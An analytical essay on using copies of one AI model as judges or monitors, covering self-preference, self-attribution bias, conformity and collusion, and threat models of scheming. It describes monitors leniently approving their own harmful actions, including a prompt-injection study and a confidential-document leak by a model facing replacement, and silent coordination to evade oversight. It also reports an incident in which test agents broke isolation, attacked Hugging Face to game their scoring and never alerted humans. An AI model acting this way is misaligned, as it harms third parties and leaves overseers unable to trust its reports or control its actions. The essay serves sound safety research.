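Most of these experiments use a judge weaker than the debaters, to imitate a human supervising a more capable AI. If the judge is another copy of the same model, it has the same knowledge as the critic, so the critique has less to add. It also has the same blind spots, so it is likely to miss any flaw that both the writer and the critic missed.

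Elasky and colleagues tested this by replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played both the proposer and the critic. They kept all the transcripts and asked only for new verdicts. The table shows the judges' macro-F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1.

| What the judge read | Weaker judge | Same model as the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
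| The answer and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| A full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

With a stronger judge, the advantage of a full debate over a one-sided defence fell from 14 points to 3.3, because that judge needed less help. Both judges performed about equally well when they had a critique to read, which suggests that the critic's ability limited how well they could do.

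A single critique still raised the score by 4.6 points over the answer alone, and by 5.7 with a simpler prompt. (With that prompt, a full debate scored only 1.9 points higher than a one-sided defence, which could be chance.) So one copy can tell another something useful even when neither knows more than the other. Part of the gain may come from looking at the problem a second time, which the judge could perhaps have done alone, as copies do in private revision.

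Older results are less favourable. Kenton and colleagues (2024) report that Khan and colleagues found debate no better than direct answering when the judge and debaters were the same model with the same information. Carro and colleagues add that in the 2024 experiments debate could even reduce accuracy under those conditions. The models in both studies were much weaker than Qwen3.5-122B. The debaters also had assigned sides, so a false answer always had an advocate, a problem that a critic doesn't create when it is free to agree.

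Adding more copies as judges brings back the problem of conformity. Carro and colleagues gave some judges in groups of seven Claude Sonnet 4 copies a false belief about the topic, then had each group read a debate and discuss it. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In groups of seven that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed groups also had different assigned personalities, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using different models.

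## Do models judge their own work too leniently?

A copy that judges another copy's work is reading something it could have written. Researchers have found three ways this can distort its judgment. They are easy to confuse but call for different remedies.

| Effect | What researchers compare | Sign of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The model's own answer and an answer from another source | The model favours its own answer even when it is no better |
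| Self-correction blind spot | The same error in the model's own reply and in a user's message | The model corrects the error only in the user's message |
| Self-attribution bias | The same action, rated in the conversation that produced it and in a fresh context | The model rates the action as safer or more correct in the original conversation |

A fresh context is a new session in which the reviewing copy does not see the conversation that produced the work.

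### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defined self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own output over text by other models or by people. In the experiments, the writer and the evaluator were copies of the same model with different prompts. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries of news articles also favoured them more strongly.

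A model can reasonably favour its own answers when they really are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated this legitimate self-preference from the harmful kind, where a model favours its own answer even though it is objectively worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Stronger models got fewer questions wrong, but when they did get one wrong, they were more biased towards their own answer than weaker models were.

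Even that may have an innocent explanation. A judge that could not answer a question is also badly placed to mark it, and might pick its own wrong answer out of confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Let $s_J(x, a, r)$ be the probability that judge $J$ votes for answer $a$ over a better answer $r$ to question $x$. If $o_J$ is the judge's own answer and $o_K$ the other model's, the real self-preference is

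$$\Delta = s_J(x, o_J, r) - s_J(x, o_K, r).$$

On one set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own answer over a better one with an average probability of 62.0%. When the worse answer came from another model, the probability was 42.7%, so self-preference accounted for only 19.3 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same subtraction reduced 35.5% to 0.3 points.

Across 37,448 comparisons from reproductions of four earlier studies, confusion of this kind explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own worse summaries than for other models'. Some self-preference remained, especially in the Qwen models. It remained even when the other model had given the same wrong answer as the judge, so a shared belief in that answer cannot fully explain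 it. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but in this test it helped some models and made the Qwen models worse.

Most of those judges are now old. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. To remove differences in writing style, the researchers had each model choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the judges rated the selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but mostly because some models chose better than others. After the researchers allowed for this and left out two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time, the average self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point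 scale.

Self-preference is therefore a smaller worry than the early work suggested. It also matters less when an AI judge chooses between two answers from copies of itself, as can happen in RLAIF, because a general bias towards the model's own output favours neither answer.

### The self-correction blind spot

Models can also fail to correct an error in their own reply that they would correct in somebody else's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in both places. In one example, a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and the planted answer is 3. The model explained that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its reply without correcting the error when it was in the model's own reply.

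If $A_{\text{own}}$ is the share of questions the model still gets right when the error is in its own reply, and $A_{\text{user}}$ the share when the error is in the user's message, the blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

The model can recognise the error here, so this differs from a blind spot that all copies share. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

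Tsui attributes the failure to training data. In the usual collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that introduce a correction, while the median reply in two large collections written by reasoning models contains 30 to 170 of them. After Llama-3.1-8B trained on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections, its blind spot on school mathematics fell from 97.1% to 34.7%. Without any training, adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

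The comparison is not quite even, because a model has to respond to a user's message but can end its own reply without considering whether the reply is right. Tsui acknowledges that the design changes both who made the error and where it appears. So the 64.5% measures how often models fail to start checking, and it may be weak evidence of how strict they are once an overseer has asked them to check.

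The planted errors also came from somebody other than the models being tested. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. For an overseer who plans to show one copy's mistakes to another copy, this result is more relevant than the one for planted errors.

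### Self-attribution bias

Suppose a coding agent writes a patch, a set of changes to a program, and the developer asks whether the patch is correct. The developer can ask in the same conversation or paste the patch into a new one. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether the choice matters, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. They compared three arrangements:

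- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it within one reply.
- **Previous turn:** the patch stands in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context:** the patch appears in a user's message in a new conversation.

The researchers could hold the action fixed and change only its place in the conversation. If the model rates the action higher when it appears as the model's own, the difference can't be explained by the action's quality or the model's preference for its style. They call this difference self-attribution bias.

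In one coding test, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated them from 0 to 10 for correctness. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, and ran each project's own tests to find out which patches worked. They then measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, using a statistic called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If $r_{\text{pass}}$ is the rating of a randomly chosen working patch and $r_{\text{fail}}$ that of a randomly chosen failing one,

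$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}}).$$

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. In a fresh context the ratings scored 0.99, which means they put about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order. The score fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn (about eight pairs in a hundred) and to 0.89 when it was in the same turn (about eleven).

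The ratings got worse because the bias favored failing patches. When the model rated patches as its own, its ratings rose only a little for working patches and more for failing ones, so the two groups moved closer together. A bias that raised every rating by one point would have left the AUROC unchanged, and the developer could have corrected it by raising the pass mark.

The effect on approvals could be larger still. Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that appeared to come from the project's maintainers and encouraged unsafe practices, such as insecure database queries. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instructions, and asked it whether to approve them. In one of their settings, self-attribution made approval five times as likely. A monitor should stop these patches,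 but the figure covers only cases where the attack had already worked, so it is not the failure rate of an ordinary coding agent.

Agents that use a computer showed a similar pattern. In one simulation, an AI assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Such extreme reversals were infrequent, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

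In some computer-use tests, a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, or substituted a safer one. The researchers excluded these cases, which makes the remaining ratings comparable but also removes some of the cases in which a model objected. The bias might therefore be smaller across all attempts.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of its code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. This does not contradict Tsui's result for reasoning models, because reasoning can prompt a model to start checking, and in this experiment the user had already asked it to check.

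### What makes the work count as the model's own

A model can tell that it is judging its own work from the wording of the request or from the structure of the conversation. If the structure causes the leniency, an overseer who relies on copies would only need to move the work to a new conversation, but if the wording causes it, the overseer would have to hide from each copy that another copy wrote the work.

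Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in a fresh context. They attributed each patch to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. A given model's average risk ratings typically varied by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these three conditions. Ratings dropped much further when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, even without a statement of who wrote it.

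The structure of the conversation also explains only part of the bias. When the researchers put one model's patch into another model's earlier reply, the inflation was usually much weaker and often vanished. This is also evidence against the idea that a request for a follow-up rating simply sounds less strict, since the request was the same whoever had written the patch. The bias was strongest when a model rated its own patch in its own earlier reply.

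The researchers suspect that models recognise their own answers, but they have not identified the mechanism. One possibility is a general tendency to favour whatever the model seems to have said before. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), researchers placed a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn and then asked a separate question. The earlier answer shifted the later one, although the conversation included no instruction to be consistent. In the smallest models, ten attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, accounted for the whole effect. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the ten most important heads accounted for only 28–40%, so a developer probably could not remove the effect by switching off one small part.

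The wording of the prompt also appears to affect scores. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a set of story elements was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, regardless of who had made the selection. The average difference was 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Compared with no label, six judges gave higher scores under the first label and lower scores under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for work labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's.

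These effects are similar in size to those Khullar and colleagues found, although the results seem to conflict. A difference of 0.43 points is about 7% of Chae and colleagues' scale, and half a point is 5% of Khullar and colleagues' scale. Khullar and colleagues considered a shift of that size minor because the structure of the conversation produced much larger ones. The tasks also differed, and the originality of a story is more a matter of opinion than the security of a program. When Chae and colleagues tried the labels on research proposals, the overall score rose by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the feasibility score fell.

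In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models judged job candidates, security software proposals and medical chatbots. Their preferences followed the identity that the researchers had assigned to them, even when it was false. The experiments tested a model's attitude to its own name, not its ability to find a fault. Still, they are a reason for an overseer to leave authorship out of the request, and the overseer loses nothing by doing so.

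In an online discussion of their paper, Khullar and colleagues pointed to ratings in which every patch was presented in a fresh context as another source's work. Models rated their own patches about as strictly as they rated other models' patches, so there was little sign that a copy recognises and favours another copy's work without the conversational cue. However, the comparison used average ratings, which can't show whether a model overlooks the particular mistakes it tends to make.

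### Why tests on fixed examples overrate a self-monitor

Before using a monitor, a developer will usually test it on a set of actions already labelled good or bad, which can be reused for every model. But people or other models produced those actions, and the bias is strongest when a monitor judges its own work, so the test can miss the bias.

| Whose patches the monitor rates | Same turn (AUROC) | Previous turn (AUROC) |
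|---|---|---|
| Fixed patches from another model | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Its own patches | 0.89 | 0.92 |

A developer who had only the first row would conclude that it is safe to ask an agent about its work in the same conversation, and would then set the pass mark too low. Suppose that, in a test on fixed examples, a monitor rates 5 of 100 failing patches at 7 or above and another 15 at 5 or 6. A developer who approves everything rated 7 or above would expect 5% of failing patches to get through. But if the monitor adds two points when it rates its own failing patches, the other 15 also pass, and 20% get through.

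The gap in the first row may come partly from a change of monitor. Khullar and colleagues attribute the figures to Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but according to a caption, Sonnet rated GPT-5's patches while GPT-5 rated its own. Their comparisons across all pairs of models are better evidence, and there too, inflation was concentrated where the same model had written and rated the work. However, models also underrated the risk of some computer actions they hadn't generated.

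A better test has the model act and then rate what it did, in the format the developer intends to use. This takes more work, because each new model produces new actions that somebody has to label. Automatic tests can label code patches, but Khullar and colleagues had no comparable ground truth for most of their other settings. A well-behaved model may also produce too few dangerous actions for the test to measure how many it would miss.

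Developers have practical reasons to keep the review in the original conversation. A follow-up question there takes less computation than a new session because the software can reuse its earlier processing of the text. Some methods, such as training a model to confess afterwards to anything it did wrong, need the original conversation. For these methods, a test on the model's own actions is especially important.

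### What a fresh context leaves in place

Moving a review to a fresh context removes the cue that causes most of the self-attribution bias. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code separates the monitor from the agent's conversation and withholds the agent's explanations. But the reviewing copy still has the same weights, so it can miss an error because it would have made the same one.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found very little practical benefit from having a model review its work in a fresh session. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each. Copies of the model reviewed the pieces either in the original session or in a fresh one that contained only the finished piece. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

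| Review by the same model | F1 | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished piece only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Original session | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not detectably better than a single review there. Song first reported a clear advantage over both, but the advantage over a single review was no longer significant without one run of original-session reviews. A later audit had found that most of the text in that run also appeared in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that it was unedited model output. The study has one author and has not been peer reviewed, so it isn't conclusive.

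Its result is also compatible with a strong self-attribution bias, because the errors were planted rather than made by the model, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias weakest in such cases. A study comparing both kinds of session on the model's own errors would be much more informative about ordinary use.

Reviews in a fresh context can still miss many errors. In Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model in separate fresh sessions, with no earlier conversation to bias them, together found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer.

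The score of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in a fresh context is a poor guide to what a second copy will catch in general, because those failing patches were evidently easy for the monitor to recognise in a new conversation. Elasky and colleagues' critics endorsed many of the wrong answers that copies of them had written. A new session or a neutral label would not help with a mistake that looks right to every copy. Goel and colleagues' finding that judges give higher marks to models with similar errors is consistent with this.

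## How does conformity differ from collusion?

Suppose a coding agent proposes a command that would delete a customer's backups, and a copy of the same model, acting as monitor, approves it. The overseer sees the same approval whether the cause is shared error, conformity or collusion. In a shared error, the monitor judges the command safe for the same reason the agent did. In conformity, the monitor has doubts but drops them because two other copies have already approved the command. In collusion, the monitor recognizes what the command would do and approves it because both copies have the goal of deleting the backups. Collusion means coordination between AI systems, with or without messages, to bring about a result their overseer would reject.

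| | Shared error | Conformity | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The same weights lead to the same mistake, without any contact | A copy moves towards an answer because other copies gave it | Copies coordinate to bring about a result their overseer would reject |
| Does the copy recognise the problem it passes? | No | Sometimes; it may lose its doubts or keep them to itself | Yes |
| What if the overseer rewards objections? | Helps only with flaws the copy can sometimes find | Gives the copy a reason to hold its ground | The copy may report minor problems and still pass those that serve its aims |
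| Where do failures fall? | On cases that mislead the model | On cases where the other copies are wrong | Where they serve the AI's aims |
| Do average test results bound the risk? | Roughly, if the test resembles real use | Roughly, if the test also uses the same arrangement of copies | No, because copies may behave well whenever they suspect a test |

A little statistics shows why the location of failures is so important. For each dangerous action, let $m$ be 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h$ be the harm the action would do. The average harm that gets through is

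$$E[mh] = E[m]\,E[h] + \text{Cov}(m,h).$$

A test of the monitor measures the miss rate, $E[m]$. If misses are unrelated to harm, their covariance is zero, and the developer can calculate the expected harm by multiplying the miss rate by the average harm. Suppose that 1,000 dangerous actions include ten disasters that cause 1,000 units of harm each, that the other 990 actions cause one unit each, and that the monitor misses 2% of the actions. If those 20 misses fall at random, the expected harm is about 220 units. If colluding copies make sure that the 20 include all ten disasters, the harm is 10,010 units, about 46 times as much, with the same miss rate.

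Collusion could also lower the miss rate during the test. Khullar and colleagues mention a scenario that researchers have imagined, in which a monitor reports a harmful action if it infers that the action is part of an evaluation, but does not report it if it infers that another copy of itself really took the action.

### The case that capable AIs will collude

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect AIs to collude once they are "smart enough to matter". On the book's website, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares using AIs to check each other to a city of sociopaths ruled by a few children. At first the sociopaths fight each other, which suits the children, and the children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This stops working once the sociopaths can take the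 chest for themselves.

Beyond the analogy, *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a monitor must be clever enough to see through the tricks of the AI it watches, yet limited enough that its own loyalty isn't a concern. If people use AIs to work out how to build a superintelligence that wants what people want, any AI with other goals permanently loses its chance of control when the work succeeds, so it has the most reason to look for allies just as the work is nearly complete. The book adds that separately trained AIs can already send each other secret messages.

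The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training would produce AIs with such motives. It defines schemers as AIs that deliberately perform well in training to gain power "for themselves or other AIs later". If performing well in training helps an AI gain power, a very wide variety of goals would lead it to scheme. The goals that would make a non-scheming AI perform equally well are much more specific. So good performance in training is weak evidence that a model isn't scheming.

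Whether copies have a reason to collude depends largely on the model's goals. Two copies in an adversarial debate are rivals if each aims only for the highest score in its own session. But if the model aims to bring about some change in the world, both copies share that aim, and the zero-sum reward for winning the debate may be small compared with what they could gain together.

### The case that collusion is fragile

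The engineer Eric Drexler thinks it is a mistake to assume that capable AIs will inevitably collude. He made the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and repeated it, with comments from 2025, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. In his view, developers can get reliable answers from AIs that they don't trust individually, provided the AIs have different knowledge, roles and objectives. One critic that doesn't collude may be enough to expose a deception.

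A simple model shows the strength of this argument and what it depends on. Suppose $n$ monitors know about a plot that succeeds only if all of them keep quiet. A monitor gains $w$ by reporting the plot, or $V$ if the plot succeeds. If each of the other monitors keeps quiet with probability $q$, independently of the rest, silence pays when

$$q^{\,n-1}\,V > w.$$

With twenty monitors and $q = 0.9$, success has to be worth more than 7.4 times the reward for reporting. With $q = 0.5$, it has to be worth over 500,000 times as much. But if the monitors are copies that all make the same decision, each can rely on the others to stay silent, and success only has to be worth more than the reward for reporting. In this case, extra copies protect against collusion no more than they protect against shared errors.

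Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that no reward compares with control of the future. They could also object to treating $q$ as fixed, because an AI is more likely to keep quiet if it expects the others to. In this model, expectations of either silence or reporting can be self-fulfilling when $V > w$. Drexler's conditions can be read as ways to prevent AIs from counting on each other's silence. The table lists these conditions, and its last column applies them to one copy monitoring another.

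| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | A copy monitoring a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs involved | Few | Many | Only two |
| Effect of one defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless complete | One report can stop the action |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | As similar as possible |
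| Communication | Free | Through a few limited channels | The overseer can restrict it |
| Decisions | Repeated and observable | One-off, with little to observe | The overseer can start a new session each time |
| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Not shared | Same training, but contexts can differ |

The two sides disagree less about copies than their general positions suggest. Drexler claims only that developers can build some arrangements in which collusion fails, and he lists similarity among the conditions that help collusion succeed. Two copies of one model are therefore close to the worst case for his argument. The two sides still disagree about whether developers can make very capable AIs different enough and keep them from communicating, when the AIs may find channels that nobody thought to close.

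Experiments on present AI systems can't settle what superhuman ones would do. Research on what makes collusion easier or harder is also at an early stage, and the Cooperative AI Foundation is still asking for work on it, including on the effect of similarity between agents. Evidence that models from different developers make similar mistakes isn't enough to establish that effect, because models can make the same mistake without having a common goal.

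### Failures that need no plot

Another view is that overseers should worry first about correlated error, because researchers have already measured it. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, they were wrong about a quarter of the time, even though the experiment gave them no reason to collude. Khullar and colleagues think the leniency bias they found probably has different causes from collusion by scheming monitors, but its consequences are similar, since in both cases a monitor is lenient towards an action it recognises as its own. Some of the problems associated with scheming can therefore appear in much weaker models that aren't scheming.

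Treating agreement among copies as shared error rather than collusion has practical advantages. A developer can measure shared errors now and check whether a remedy reduces them, and the work is worthwhile even if no model ever schemes. People usually dismiss worries about collusion by saying that current models are not capable or ambitious enough for it, but that reply does not apply to shared errors.

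However, if colluding copies behave well when tested, the longer record of shared errors than of collusion is weak evidence about which will eventually do more harm. Conformity and collusion also call for partly different precautions. Better training data could remove a blind spot without changing a model's motives, and improving its motives could leave all its blind spots in place.

### What good character would fix

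A developer might try to prevent collusion by training a model to be honest and to care about the people it works for. If this succeeds, every copy will have the same good character because all the copies share the same weights. A copy will then have no motive to sabotage its work, and the copy checking that work will have no motive to conceal sabotage. But an honest copy will still approve a flawed program if it believes the program is sound, and ten copies that share this belief will all sincerely approve it.

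Honesty arguably requires a reviewer to report how sure it is and what it didn't check, as well as what it believes. Reporting this way can help against conformity. In a cascade, the third copy may find a flaw but report "safe" because two earlier copies did. If it also reports the flaw, the fourth copy has new evidence, and the chain of reviewers can recover.

The reply is less convincing when the copies share errors. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, so that statements it makes with 99% confidence are true 99% of the time. If a copy approves 10,000 commands with 99% confidence in each, about 100 of the approvals will be wrong. The overseer knows roughly how many are wrong but not which ones, and a second copy with the same doubts about the same commands can't help find them.

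Suppose the copy is less confident about 500 of the commands, and 90 of the mistakes are among them. A person who reviews those 500 might catch all 90. But the copy confidently approved the other ten mistakes, so its reports of doubt wouldn't help the person find them.

An honest copy could also point out that it is a copy of the model that wrote the work, so its approval adds little. That would stop the overseer from counting ten approvals as ten independent opinions, although it wouldn't reveal the flaw. The developer also has to know that the model's good character is real. If Carlsmith is right that many different goals could lead an AI to perform well in training, a schemer could pass for a model of good character.

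### How harmless agreement becomes dangerous

Nobody chooses where an ordinary shared error falls, which makes it easier to live with than collusion. Training can change this even if no copy intends any harm. Suppose a model writes answers and a copy of it judges them. At first 80% of the answers are right, 18% contain errors that the judge usually notices, and 2% contain errors in a blind spot that writer and judge share. The judge approves 90% of the right answers, 10% of those with noticeable errors, and 99% of those with blind-spot errors, which happen to look especially convincing. In each round, training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often the judge approves it. After $t$ rounds, the ratio of blind-spot errors to right answers is

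$$\frac{2}{80}\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^{t}.$$

| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers the judge approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| 40 | 46.9% | 94.8% |

Accuracy improves at first because training removes the errors that the judge can detect. Then accuracy collapses while the judge's approval keeps rising. The writer doesn't have to recognize that its answers are wrong for this to happen, because training reinforces the kind of answer that most often wins the judge's approval.

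These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the judge approving blind-spot errors more often than right answers. If it approved both equally often, the ratio between them would never change. But Kenton and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern when they actually trained a writer without a critic. The writer's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. Their judge was a weaker model from the same family, so the experiment doesn't show how an exact copy would do as the judge.

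Any judge, human or AI, has weaknesses that a writer model could find during training. When the judge is a copy of the writer, it is already likely to miss the mistakes the writer naturally makes, so the writer may need little training to find those weaknesses.

Outsiders who do intend harm can also find blind spots. Suppose only one in 10,000 of an attacker's attempts gets past a monitor. The monitor would look excellent in a test on ordinary attempts. But an attacker who can privately try 30,000 variations on the same model has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. That variation will probably also work against many other developers who use the model in a similar way, although sampling noise and different prompts may sometimes stop it.

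Adding a second monitor with unrelated weaknesses would make the attacker's search much harder, but adding a second copy of the same monitor would barely change it. One attack can also exploit a model as both writer and reviewer. Khullar and colleagues used planted comments to get a model to follow a harmful instruction and write patches, which the same model was then more likely to approve when they appeared as its own work.

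Training and attackers can both make the covariance between misses and harm in the earlier formula positive, so that misses are more likely where the harm is greater. A miss rate that the developer measured before either had an effect then no longer limits the damage, even if every copy is honest.

### Copies that expect each other to reason alike

Copies might coordinate without communicating, because each can predict the other's choice by considering what it would do itself. Suppose two copies that can't contact each other both learn of a plan that their overseer would reject. If both keep quiet, each gets 3 points. If both report the plan, each gets 1. If only one reports it, that copy gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

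Reporting gains a copy one point whatever the other copy does, so a copy that considers only the effects of its own choice will report the plan. But a copy might instead treat its choice as evidence of what the other will choose. If the two make the same choice with probability $p$, its expected score is $3p$ from silence and $p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 3p$ from reporting. Silence then looks better whenever $p$ is above two thirds, and for two copies with similar contexts $p$ could be close to 1. This puzzle is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and philosophers have long disagreed about which kind of reasoning is correct in it, but it matters more to an overseer which kind a model uses.

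Copies that keep quiet to bring about a forbidden result are colluding, even though an overseer would find nothing in their messages. Two copies that both skip a tedious test because the model tends to skip such tests are not colluding. They share a habit, and each would skip the test even if it expected the other to run it.

One case is harder to classify as either conformity or collusion. A monitor has slight doubts about a patch but approves it because the other reviewers are copies of the same model and it expects them to approve the patch anyway. The monitor has no forbidden aim, so it is not colluding. Its behavior is closer to conformity, but it is conforming to answers the other reviewers have not given yet. Hiding their answers would not prevent this, because the monitor is relying on a prediction.

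A copy may be able to predict that another copy will keep quiet, but it can't predict information that only the other copy has. Suppose an agent hides a flaw in one of a hundred files. To pass that file while honestly reporting problems in the others, the monitor must either find the flaw itself or recognize a secret mark that both copies thought of independently. Restricting communication, as Drexler recommends, can therefore make targeted collusion harder while doing little against a general policy of silence.

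### Why agents joined the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found ways to use a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated why and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

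Many of the 500 agents that did not take part had probably stopped running before the attack began or never encountered it, so these totals don't mean that 500 agents refused. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board at the time, over 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

The agents had security tasks to solve, and many had received tasks that were impossible, because of an unintended fault in the test. They wanted to find another way to get a passing score. METR had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each could have several motives:

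| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored their tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to shared resources or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' interest in scoring came partly from a shared mistake. Agents had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would check how they obtained their answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out. Agents also repeated this belief on the message board, so some may have formed it on their own and others may have picked it up from their peers.

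But shared error can't explain the decision to attack another company. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task, and many recognised that it wasn't. Some also had ethical doubts, and at least one did not take part because it considered the activity malicious, but such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

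That remark sounds like conformity, and how quickly agents joined would fit a cascade. However, newcomers also got information from the board, including reports that the attack was making progress. An agent that read the same reports without seeing hundreds of peers take part might have joined anyway. METR had no such agents for comparison, so its report can't show how many agents joined because others had. Many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so they didn't get the idea of cheating from their peers.

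The incident was also collusion in the sense used here, since the agents coordinated to bring about a result they knew was unauthorised. It weakens the claim that correlated error is the only failure of this kind anyone has observed. It is also a reason for caution about Drexler's conditions. The group's size should have made collusion harder, but nearly all its members were copies of one model with a common problem and an open channel between them. One agent's refusal didn't stop the others, because the attack didn't need everyone.

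But the agents were mainly trying to pass a test, unlike the plotters that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans, as opposed to automated checks. The incident also doesn't show that a copy acting as a monitor would have kept quiet, since none of these agents had that job or any reward for reporting the others.

The agents' behaviour complicates the argument about good character. Agents often shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some described this as altruistic. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain some of the behaviour. Loyalty and generosity towards other agents can look like virtues, but they are no substitute for honesty towards the overseer. In one sweep of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases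 in which an agent considered alerting humans or reporting the activity outside the group, and none in which an agent tried to alert a human. Agents thought that reporting wasn't their job, saw no easy way to do it, or treated the message board as the proper authority.

Peer influence sometimes restrained agents instead. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to data. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The first agent dropped it after that single objection, although both agents were part of a group that was doing much worse things.

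GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis behind this evidence, including the table of motives, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR relied on it because the transcripts were far too long for its three investigators to read, and they didn't have time to check the table in detail. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When METR asked for a second review, another copy suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the action. METR found no specific sign that either copy was lying, but it couldn't rule out deliberate deception in the analysis as a whole.

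## How can an overseer find out why copies agree?

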